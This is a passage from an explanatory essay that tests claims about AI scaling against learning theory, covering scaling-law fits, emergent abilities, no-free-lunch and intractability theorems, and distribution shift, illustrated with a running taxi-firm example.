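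None of this work casts doubt on the smooth fall in loss. But for two years the industry's best forecasters had the wrong recipe for allocating compute, even though the loss of the models they built with it fell about as they had expected. So an accurate forecast of a recipe's results isn't evidence that the recipe is the best one.

### What the formula counts as data

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based largely on practical experience of training models, holds that clear laws exist only for validation loss on a fixed distribution of data. Researchers measure validation loss on text they set aside from the same collection as the training text. The taxi firm could do the same by holding back one in a hundred of last year's rides and testing its network on them. If the error on those rides fell, the firm would still learn little about traffic after the main bridge closed,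 and Hoffmann's formula has no symbol for such a change.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on text from other sources, including books and Wikipedia. The loss on this text was higher, but it fell roughly in step with the loss on the training collection. This suggests that the improvement carries over to other ordinary English prose, though it doesn't show how models perform when the data differ more from the training collection.

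The constants also depend on the text used for training. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on C4, a public collection of web pages, and assumed that α and β were equal. Its constants give a floor of about 1.87 and, for Gopher's budget, a model of about 70 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion from the original formula. Some of that difference must be due to the faulty fit, but the floor would still change with the text, since some kinds of writing are harder to predict than others.

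Every token in D also counts as new. Companies that run short of good text can train on the same text several times, and the same researchers found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text. After that, further passes quickly lose value. Weng's review discusses a 2026 model that adds a penalty for memorising repeated text, which is larger for larger models. As she warns, both are curves fitted to experiments, and no theory yet explains them.

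Finally, D doesn't measure the quality of the data. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who doubts that bigger is always better, has collected cases of small models that beat much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's account of her argument, cites Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperforms Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. Meta trained Llama on 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Hoffmann's formula predicts a lower loss for Falcon (1.88) than for Llama (1.95), so anyone who relied on it would have picked the wrong model. However, the formula's constants weren't fitted to either model's data, and the comparison uses benchmark scores, which also depend on training after the first stage. These caveats are also good reasons not to predict what a model can do from its size and the quantity of its training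 text.

### From loss to ability

In "AI Scaling Myths" (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, which hardly matters to users. Their main objection was that users care about what the model can do, and no similar law describes when new abilities appear.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported that on some tasks, such as arithmetic in several steps, small models did no better than chance, while models above a certain size did well. Wei and his colleagues called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

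Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right with probability p. The chance of a correct answer is then p^10. If p improves steadily with scale from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent. On a small test, 0.1 per cent looks like zero, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic mostly became smooth curves. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two methods of marking, neither of which gives partial credit.

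This removes much of the mystery, but most of the difficulty of prediction remains. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and the user wants to know how often that will happen. In the example, a forecaster who expects p to be 0.97 when it is actually 0.95 will predict 74 per cent correct answers instead of 60. Even that forecast requires a curve for p on this particular task, which the overall loss does not provide.

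In a later paper, Schaeffer and others described a further problem with multiple-choice tests. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the right answer relative to the wrong ones. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.3, but raises that of a wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.35. It now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the right answer. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong answer as well.

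Performance on some single tasks can be forecast, but a company often cannot tell beforehand which ones. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing results in "Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks" (2025) and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. In the rest, performance jumped, levelled off, got worse with scale or followed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could make a predictable task unpredictable. However, OpenAI was able to forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute.

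### The steady rise of the averages

Defenders of scale can answer that performance should be judged across many tasks rather than on single ones. If a hundred abilities each jump at a different model size, their average will rise smoothly, just as the average height of a class does although each child grows in spurts.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, publishes an average of this sort, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method is similar to the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. A statistical procedure estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using the values that best fit all the scores. The index can therefore place a model without a score on every benchmark, and it keeps working when older benchmarks become too easy. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by giving one 2024 model 130 points and GPT-5 150.

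The best score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026), Epoch gave that model 167, the highest so far. There has been no sign of a halt, and the mixed results on single tasks did not mean that progress had become erratic or was about to stop.

But the index has not risen at a constant pace. It gained about 16 points in the 21 months to December 2024 and about 25 in the next 21. A forecast that extended the earlier pace would have put it at about 158 by September 2026, but it reached 167. Since the autumn of 2024 the pace has been fairly steady, at around 14 points a year by Epoch's estimate.

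More importantly for the prediction claim, the index tracks progress over time, whereas a scaling law relates performance to parameters, data and compute. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, companies used far more compute, but they also improved their data, found more efficient methods and added much more reinforcement learning. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* cites an estimate by researchers at Tsinghua University that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. If that is even roughly right, a good part of the rise would have happened without larger models. The index is strong evidence that the industry as a whole keeps improving at a roughly predictable pace, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from scale.

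### What "the log of the resources" adds

Altman's *Three Observations* describes intelligence as roughly the logarithm of resources. This formula is looser than any of the scaling laws and has a different mathematical form, although it sounds like a summary of them.

In Hoffmann's formula, each hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the remaining reducible loss if parameters and text each grow tenfold. The first such increase after Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.12, the next by 0.06 and the one after that by 0.03. If loss instead fell with the logarithm of compute, each hundredfold increase would lower it by the same amount, with no floor.

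The two can be made to agree. If one defines intelligence as

I = −log(L − E),

then each halving of the reducible loss counts as one equal step, and I does grow roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. But this is a choice of units. Hoffmann's experiments don't show that the second halving makes a model as much cleverer as the first did. Branwen would have said it does more, because the last bits are the deepest, while someone who thinks the last bits are mostly obscure names and dates would say it does less.

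Altman also combined training compute, data and the compute used for answering into one quantity, but in Hoffmann's formula the loss depends heavily on how the money is divided between model size and text. A company that kept a model at 70 billion parameters and spent everything on text could not bring the loss below 1.69 + 0.083, or about 1.77, however much it spent. The formula does not include compute for answering. Spending "arbitrary amounts of money" can reduce loss predictably only if the company divides the money well, and the history of the first recipe suggests that even experts can get that wrong.

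## Whether a network can learn anything from enough examples

Scaling laws come from experiments with particular collections of text and images, so they cannot show whether the fitting claim holds for every task. Mathematicians, however, can reason about all tasks at once. A network can match a behaviour only if some setting of its parameters produces that behaviour, the examples contain enough information to distinguish it from other behaviours, and training can find the right setting in a feasible time. The theoretical results differ for each condition.

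### What a network can represent

George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with a single layer of artificial neurons between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes. A function is continuous if tiny changes in the input never make the output jump. Let f be such a function of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest error one will accept. Then there is a finite number of neurons, N, and a setting of the parameters a, w and b, for which

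|f(x) − Σⱼ aⱼ · σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)| < ε

for every input x, where the sum runs over the N neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant and passes the result through σ, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Kurt Hornik showed in 1991 that the S shape is not essential, since any continuous, bounded curve will do as long as it is not flat. Mathematicians call these results universal approximation theorems.

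The universal approximation theorems are easiest to understand with one input. A steep S-curve is almost a step, and enough small steps of the right heights make a staircase that closely follows any continuous curve. If the duration of a taxi ride depended only on distance, a hundred neurons could give a separate estimate for each of a hundred bands of distance. With ten inputs, each cut into a hundred bands, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations, and a network that treated every combination separately would need at least that many neurons. Cybenko's theorem guarantees that some finite number of neurons is enough, but the network may be far too large to build. The theorem also provides no method for finding the parameters from examples, and it covers only inputs within the chosen range.

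Even so, the theorem changes what a critic has to show. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Michael Guerzhoy (2026) sorted well-known objections to language models by the kind of limit they involve. Some concern what a model can represent. An n-gram model, for example, is a table that predicts the next word from a fixed number of previous words, and no such table can add two integers of arbitrary length. Guerzhoy takes "stochastic parrots", the phrase Emily Bender and her co-authors coined for language models in 2021, as a comparison with n-grams. LeCun's complaint that language models have no model of the world concerns learning, because a large enough network could presumably contain one, but training on text might not produce it. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of objections are about learning, even when they sound like claims about what networks can represent.

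### What the examples settle

Suppose the taxi firm records thirty yes-or-no facts about each ride, such as whether it was raining and whether it was rush hour, and wants to predict whether the ride will run late. There are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible combinations of facts. A rule gives an answer, late or on time, for every combination, so the number of possible rules is

2^1,073,741,824,

which has about 323 million digits.

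If the firm has accurate records of a million rides, each with a different combination of facts, then 2^(1,073,741,824 − 1,000,000), or 2^1,072,741,824, rules fit them all. For any combination not yet recorded, exactly half of these rules predict a late ride, because each rule has a twin that differs only in its answer for that combination. A billion different rides would eliminate almost all the rules and leave about 74 million combinations unrecorded. The 2^73,741,824 rules that still fit would be evenly divided on each of those combinations, so the records would give no information about whether a ride with a new combination will be late.

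David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if all possible rules count equally, every learning method has the same average error on cases outside its training data. This is one of several results called "no free lunch" theorems. For yes-or-no answers without noise, the average error is one half, so a method that does better than chance on some rules must do worse on others, and making the network larger does not change this.

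The picture changes completely if the learner can exclude most rules in advance. The sample complexity of a task is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose the learner considers K rules, one of which is correct. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of rides has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m of agreeing with m random rides, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any of the bad rules survives is therefore at most K · e^(−εm), and to keep this below δ the firm needs

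m ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This is the source of the logarithm in Valiant's result, on which Sutskever relied.

Suppose a ride is late only when several conditions hold together, such as rain, rush hour and no motorway on the route. A rule can then require each of the thirty facts to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, which gives 3³⁰ possible rules, or about 206 trillion. To be 99 per cent sure of an error below 1 per cent, the firm needs about 3,800 rides. If it allows all 2^1,073,741,824 possible rules, the same formula gives 74 billion rides, about seventy times the number of possible combinations of the thirty facts.

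Researchers call such a built-in preference for some rules over others an inductive bias. The usual reply to Wolpert is that nobody needs to learn a rule drawn at random from all the possible ones. Nearly all of those rules have no pattern, so the shortest way to describe one is to list about a billion answers. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that human behaviour is much more orderly than these random rules. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the images people look at are built up from edges, shapes and objects. AlexNet succeeded partly because its design suited such images. As Hume saw, it is a fact about this universe that the world has learnable patterns, and no theorem about learning can prove it.

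The reply is convincing, but accepting it means dropping the word "any". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows why with a short theorem about a finite set of tasks. Across every possible way of distributing probability among the tasks, the lowest average score a system can get is its score on its worst task. A system that does almost perfectly on 999 tasks and scores zero on the thousandth has an average of zero if only the thousandth ever comes up. The proof is hardly deeper than this example, but it follows that a claim of general competence has to specify which distributions of tasks it covers, and Altman's "any distribution of data" does not.

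### The ideal learner

Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s what it would mean to prefer simple rules as a matter of principle. Write the data as a string of bits, x, and consider every computer program whose output begins with x. Give each program p a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, ℓ(p), and add up the weights:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The prediction for the next bit comes from comparing the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 to that of the programs that continue with 1. A rule such as "late if it rains at rush hour" might take 200 bits to write as a program, and would then have a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰. A rule that needs a table of a billion answers has a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000,000). Rules that fit the data equally well therefore no longer count equally, which breaks the tie between their predictions for unseen cases.

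Solomonoff proved a limit on this method's total error. Suppose a program of L bits can simulate the source of the data. At each step, take the gap between the predicted and true probabilities of the next bit, and square it. The expected sum of these squares over an infinite sequence is at most about 0.35 · L. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the expected sum is below 350, so the gaps must shrink towards zero. The method needs no prior knowledge of the subject. It is arguably the mathematical ideal of Altman's remark about learning the rules behind any distribution.

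No computer can carry the method out, because that would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will ever produce the right output. A more practical relative exists for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, build on a result of Leonid Levin and Solomonoff about a universal solver, a single procedure that can do any such task. If A is the best program for the task and takes time T_A(x) on problem x, the universal solver takes at most

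T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x).

The factor does not depend on the problem, but it can be enormous. If A is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, the universal solver could take 10³⁰ times as long as A.

Achille and Soatto describe learning as a way to reduce this factor. Experience with earlier problems lets a solver describe useful programs in fewer bits, and each bit saved halves the search, so saving 40 bits makes it about a trillion times faster. On this account, a system with unlimited time would not need to learn anything, since it could try every answer until one passed the check. Better scores from more compute are therefore weak evidence of insight unless one also counts the time spent.

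Real networks have some of the bias towards simplicity found in Solomonoff's method. Kalimeris and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained by the standard procedure learn simple functions first, then increasingly complex ones. This helps to explain why networks do well on ordinary data even though, by Wolpert's theorem, they have no guarantee of doing so. But a rule that can be written as a short program can still be very hard for a network to learn.

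### Simple rules that training may never find

Suppose the taxi firm's rides run late whenever an odd number of facts in some secret group are true. Computer scientists call this the parity of the group. The rule takes only a line or two of code, and a small network can represent it. With thirty facts there are only 2³⁰ possible groups, so the formula for sample complexity gives about 2,500 rides, fewer than it gives for the combinations of rain and rush hour.

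With parity, almost no small change to the network noticeably lowers the loss, so ordinary training has almost nothing to guide it. A guess that contains fourteen of the fifteen facts in the secret group, and no others, agrees with the true rule on exactly half of all combinations, the same as a guess that contains none of them. *The subset parity learning problem* compares this to searching with a box that reports "warmer" or "colder" but almost always picks the word at random. Sutskever's networks failed on strings of 31 digits in a special case of this problem, where the group is the whole string.

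If the records contain no errors, a computer can learn parity quickly without a neural network. Each ride gives an equation about which facts belong to the group, and the computer can solve a few dozen such equations at once by the elimination method taught in schools. That method breaks down if some records are wrong. If one in ten is wrong, a batch of thirty equations has about a 4 per cent chance of being entirely correct, so the firm can keep trying different batches. With a thousand facts, the chance that a batch of a thousand equations contains no error is about 2 in 10⁴⁶, which is too small for retrying to be practical.

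A few thousand rides would still be enough to identify the secret group, because the right group agrees with about 90 per cent of the records and every other group with about half. But nobody knows how to find the group from those records in a reasonable time. The best methods known are only somewhat faster than trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. No one has proved that a fast method is impossible, but cryptographers trust that it is and have designed encryption schemes that would fail if someone found one.

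Whether learning is feasible also depends on what the learner has to do. *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some families of rules it is easy to learn to create examples but infeasible to learn to classify cases. A system may therefore produce convincing examples of something without being able to judge whether a given case is an example of it.

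### Van Rooij's theorem

Some cognitive scientists have argued that human behaviour as a whole is infeasible to learn. The best-known version of this argument is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that making a human-like system by machine learning is intractable, whatever the method.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For an input of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps takes a million, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰. The class P contains the tractable yes-or-no problems, and the class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose solutions a computer can check in tractable time. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where a completed grid is easy to check but finding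 one seems to require trying many possibilities. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no NP-hard problem is tractable, but nobody has proved that they do.

Van Rooij's group imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, with no errors or bias. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour b. For each situation, B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show, and B is the set of all behaviours. Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, to look for a program A no longer than K bits. The program counts as human-like if

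Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of their length. If there are a thousand possible behaviours and people might show ten of them, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. For situations of 1,000 bits, a margin of 1/n² would raise the required success rate to 1.0001 per cent. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible. The group deliberately set the bar this low so that a proof of failure would seem to apply to any serious attempt.

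The proof uses an artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a computer receives samples of n-bit strings, each with a one-bit label. The computer is told that either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and it must decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions.

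1. Suppose there is a fast learning method, M, that meets Ingenia's goal.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give M its samples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the most accurate.
4. If a perfect program exists, at least one of M's programs will very probably beat chance by a clear margin. If no small program can beat chance, none of M's programs will.
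5. The score of the best program therefore reveals which half of the promise is true, in tractable time.
6. Hirahara's result rules this out, so M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI made in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may seem impressive but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without a tractable way to make it, and that their theorem rules out any such method.

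### Which distribution the proof is about

Guerzhoy objects that the symbol D changes meaning between the description of Ingenia's task and the proof. When van Rooij's group introduces the task, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours. In the proof, D can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples in tractable time. M must work on all such distributions to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, but Ingenia only needs a method that works on the human one. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and fail on Hirahara's strings without contradicting the proof.

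He tests the argument by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "image recognition on ImageNet". No step of the mathematics changes, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet AlexNet learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. It concerns the worst case, and a problem can be intractable in the worst case even when most of the cases people meet are easy. The standard example in computer science is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It is NP-hard, but Guerzhoy notes in *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive* that programs for it work well on some distributions of formulas and badly on others.

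Van Rooij's group limits D to distributions that a computer can sample, and van Rooij has stressed this limit. Guerzhoy answers that the limit excludes very little, because it still allows distributions in which people mostly utter strings that no real person would produce, or in which a cryptographic scrambling function generates every reply.

A defender could argue that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so human behaviour contains problems as hard as Hirahara's. Guerzhoy doubts that people do carry out arbitrary algorithms. Where they do, the data could include their intermediate steps or the program they followed, which would make the behaviour much easier to learn. If the data leave out a secret key, learning is impossible, but another person could not predict the encrypted message either, so the failure would hardly make a machine less human-like.

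The low standard for success makes this defence even harder. Success is averaged over situations, so a program can fail in a few impossible ones and still meet the standard. Suppose that 1 per cent of situations at every length were simple greetings. A program that answered greetings properly and guessed at random elsewhere would beat chance by almost a full percentage point and count as human-like. To defend the theorem, one would have to show that nearly all human behaviour is unpredictable to any feasible learner, but ordinary conversation is plainly more predictable than that.

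Guerzhoy's paper came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In his taxonomy of the same year, he added an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that speak. If producing such creatures were intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a good reason to doubt that making a mind is intractable by every route, but it has less force against the narrower claim that learning from records of behaviour is intractable. Evolution worked through natural selection over billions of years, not from a list of situations and correct responses.

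Van Rooij and colleagues proved that, on standard assumptions, no feasible method can learn every distribution a computer can sample, even slightly better than chance and even when a small program could do the task perfectly. Guerzhoy regards this as well known since Valiant's work in 1984. The result still refutes Altman's sentence if "any distribution" means literally any and "learn" means learn in practice. The fitting claim does hold with no limit on examples or compute; for example, a firm that recorded all 1,073,741,824 combinations could look up the answer.

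Neither side has shown whether human behaviour as a whole is feasible to learn. Guerzhoy says he has not proved it tractable, and a proof either way would need a mathematical description of human behaviour that nobody has. The evidence therefore has to come from training and testing networks. So far it favours the fitting claim for photographs, speech and ordinary text, where large networks have learned tasks that no theorem guaranteed they could learn. Even for Dr Ingenia, though, success means matching people in situations drawn from the same distribution as her examples.

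## Distribution shift and whether more data removes it

The theory behind learning from examples assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. In practice they often don't, and critics of scale rest much of their case on this. Defenders reply that inputs will seldom be new to a network trained on nearly everything. Wider training data helps with some changes in distribution much more than with others, so which side is right depends on what has changed.

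### Three ways conditions can change

Let x be an input, such as the facts about a taxi ride, and y the outcome, late or on time. The training distribution gives every pair a probability P(x, y). A distribution shift occurs when the pairs a model meets in use follow some other distribution, Q(x, y). The cause may be the weather, a new set of customers or the system's own actions. The probability of a pair can be split in two ways:

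P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

where P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome given the input. In covariate shift, the inputs change, P(x), but the relation P(y | x) stays the same. In label shift, the outcomes become more or less frequent, P(y), but each outcome still goes with the same kinds of input. In concept shift, the relation P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input now tends to have a different outcome.

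Suppose the taxi firm's network knows only whether it is snowing. Snow falls on 10 per cent of the rides in the records. In clear weather 99 per cent of rides are on time, and in snow 59 per cent are late. The best rule for these records is to predict "late" in snow and "on time" otherwise, and its accuracy is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95.

Then a hard winter brings snow on 80 per cent of rides. The effect of snow on a ride has not changed, but accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.59, or 67 per cent. The network always predicted snowy rides poorly, but they used to be too rare to lower the average much.

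Suppose instead that snow stays at 10 per cent but the main bridge closes, and 90 per cent of rides in clear weather are now late. The distribution of inputs is the same as before, but accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.59, or about 15 per cent.

Medical screening gives a clear example of label shift. A network might correctly classify 95 per cent of sick patients and 95 per cent of healthy ones at a clinic where half the patients are sick. If a health service then uses it to screen the public, and 1 person in 100 is sick, then among 10,000 people it flags 95 of the 100 who are sick and 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy. It is still 95 per cent accurate, but 84 per cent of its alarms are false. A doctor who knows the new rate of illness can correct for this with a short calculation, without retraining the network.

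### A limit on the damage

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do after a shift. Their theorem covers yes-or-no tasks. Call the training conditions S and the new conditions T, and let H be the set of rules the learner can choose from. Then for every rule h in H, apart from a sampling error that shrinks with more data,

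ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the rule's error in the new conditions. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is its error in the training conditions, which is the part that more data of the same kind can reduce.

The second term measures how much the inputs differ between S and T. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of cases, and ½ · d is the largest amount by which that share can differ between S and T. In the hard winter, ½ · d is 0.7, because two rules that differ only about snow disagree on 10 per cent of rides before the change and 80 per cent after it. An engineer can estimate d without knowing any outcomes by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, since d is larger when they are easier to tell apart.

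The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the errors in S and T that any single rule in H achieves. According to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), λ is zero if the true relation between input and outcome is the same in both conditions and H contains it. For the taxi firm, λ is above zero even without a change, because snow alone does not determine whether a ride is late.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the lowest total error, meaning its error rate in training plus its error rate in the new conditions. In the new conditions, the error rate of h is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ · d higher than in training. In training, the rules can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. The error rate of h in the new conditions is therefore at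 most its training error rate, plus ½ · d, plus the total error of h*.

For the taxi firm, H contains the four possible rules about snow, and the numbers are as follows.

| Change | Training error | ½ · d | λ | Upper limit | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow on 20 per cent of rides | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Snow on 80 per cent of rides | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 0.33 |
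| Main bridge closes | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The limit is loose, and for the hard winter it is above 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out. With the closed bridge, the inputs have not changed, so d is zero and comparing old and new inputs gives no warning. The closure raises only λ, which nobody can measure without outcomes from the new conditions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that, for a related reason, engineers' attempts to make two sets of inputs look more alike may not help if no rule does well on both.

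Data from the new conditions helps. If training gives weight α to new examples and 1 − α to old ones, Ben-David and colleagues show that the weighted error differs from the error in the new conditions by at most (1 − α)(½ · d + λ). Giving new examples half the weight therefore halves the maximum difference, compared with giving them none. But new examples are usually scarce, and a model that relies on a handful of them will fit patterns that appear in them only by chance.

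### Models that agree in training and differ in use

Even if some rule works in both conditions, training may not produce it. Suppose that in the firm's records every snowy ride was under the winter timetable and every clear one under the summer timetable. The rules "late in snow" and "late under the winter timetable" fit those records equally well, but they give different predictions for the first snowy day in October, when the summer timetable still applies. Another million rides from the same years would not show which rule is right.

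If two rules disagree on a fraction q of cases in the training distribution, m examples will include about qm cases that distinguish them. When q is one in a million, for example, a billion examples will include about a thousand such cases. More data from the same distribution may therefore be enough to distinguish the rules when q is small, but not when it is zero.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguished this from cases in which the training data themselves favour the wrong rule. In one such case, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous.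 The ink was a good clue in those pictures, so every well-trained copy of the network would probably have had the same fault.

Underspecified models behave differently from one training run to the next. The team trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and patient records several times each, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters. In all four areas, models with equivalent scores on ordinary held-out data behaved differently on stress tests, which check performance in particular conditions that matter in practice. A good model may therefore well be among those that training could produce, but the usual test score cannot identify it.

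Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that large models have the same problem. They also draw on a result about an idealised statistical learner that chooses between a simple solution and a more complex, more accurate one. After n examples, the log of the odds in favour of the simple solution is roughly

k · log n − g · n

where k is the extra complexity of the accurate solution and g is its advantage in loss per example. If k is 10 and g is 0.001, the learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 117,000 examples, and the accurate one after that. More data helps in this case because the accurate solution has a real advantage on the training distribution. If the two have equal loss there, g is zero and the learner prefers the simple one however large n becomes. That is welcome if the simple solution is arithmetic and the other is a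 table of memorised sums, but not if the simple solution is a shortcut. Ordinary training only resembles this idealised learner, so the numbers illustrate the idea and do not predict what a real network will do.

### The case for broad data

The obvious remedy is to collect data from more places. A few snowy October days would expose the timetable rule, and records from a hundred cities would expose many other shortcuts. In the theorem's terms, broad data reduces d by changing S to include conditions that were previously new. This is the best reply from defenders of scale, because a critic then has to name something that trillions of words do not cover.

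Dario Amodei made a stronger claim to Patel in 2026. He said that GPT-2 had generalised because it was trained on broad text, and that the same thing was now happening in reinforcement learning as companies moved from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks. He expected a model that had practised enough kinds of task to cope with others, so the training did not aim to cover every skill, just as pretraining does not cover every way of putting words together. Patel was puzzled that companies still build training environments for particular programs, such as Slack.

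More data might reduce the effect of distribution shift in two ways. The first is coverage, meaning that a wide training set leaves few conditions outside it. The second is transfer, meaning that a model trained on many conditions also does better in those that are still outside. Coverage may be enough for a user who never meets anything unusual, but the generality claim requires transfer. The two are hard to tell apart in a language model, because almost any test question resembles something in its training text, but easier with images, because anyone can see whether an image is a photograph or a drawing.

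### Photographs and drawings

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs of ImageNet's thousand categories, following the original procedure for building its test set as closely as they could. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports that existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. The networks that did best on the old test generally did best on the new one too, so they had not merely adapted to the old test. The new photographs seem to have been slightly harder, so even a careful attempt to reproduce the distribution had shifted it.

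CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, seemed much less fragile. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, over 300 times as many pictures as AlexNet was trained on. CLIP learns which captions go with which pictures, so it can classify a new picture by picking the caption that fits best, such as "a photo of a dog". Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that one version was right on 63 per cent of ImageNet's ordinary test photographs, 56 per cent of Recht's and 42 per cent of a set of sketches of the same categories. They would expect a network trained on ImageNet that scored 68 per cent on the photographs to score only about 14 per cent on the sketches.

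CLIP was trained on more data than earlier networks, but it also used captions, a different training objective and pictures from different sources. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They defined robustness as how far a model's accuracy on unusual pictures exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary ones would predict. Robustness depended mainly on which distribution the training pictures came from. The number of pictures, the captions and the objective had little or no effect.

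This counts against the view that quantity alone made CLIP robust, but it does not show what was special about the web pictures. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes Fang's team as crediting the diversity of the pictures, but calls the source of CLIP's robustness an open question. Another possibility is that the web is full of sketches. In that case, CLIP's training data already covered them, and its scores on sketches reveal little about transfer to unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

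Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2023 with LAION, a public collection of web pictures like the one used to train CLIP. About 3 per cent of the test sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69 per cent of the sketches with near-duplicates, but only 35 per cent of those with no close match. The team then removed 8.3 million pictures from a collection of about 200 million because they were more similar to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet was. A model retrained on the rest scored 45 per cent on the sketches, down from 50 per cent but still far above the expected 14. Close resemblance to the test pictures therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and transfer looked like the better explanation.

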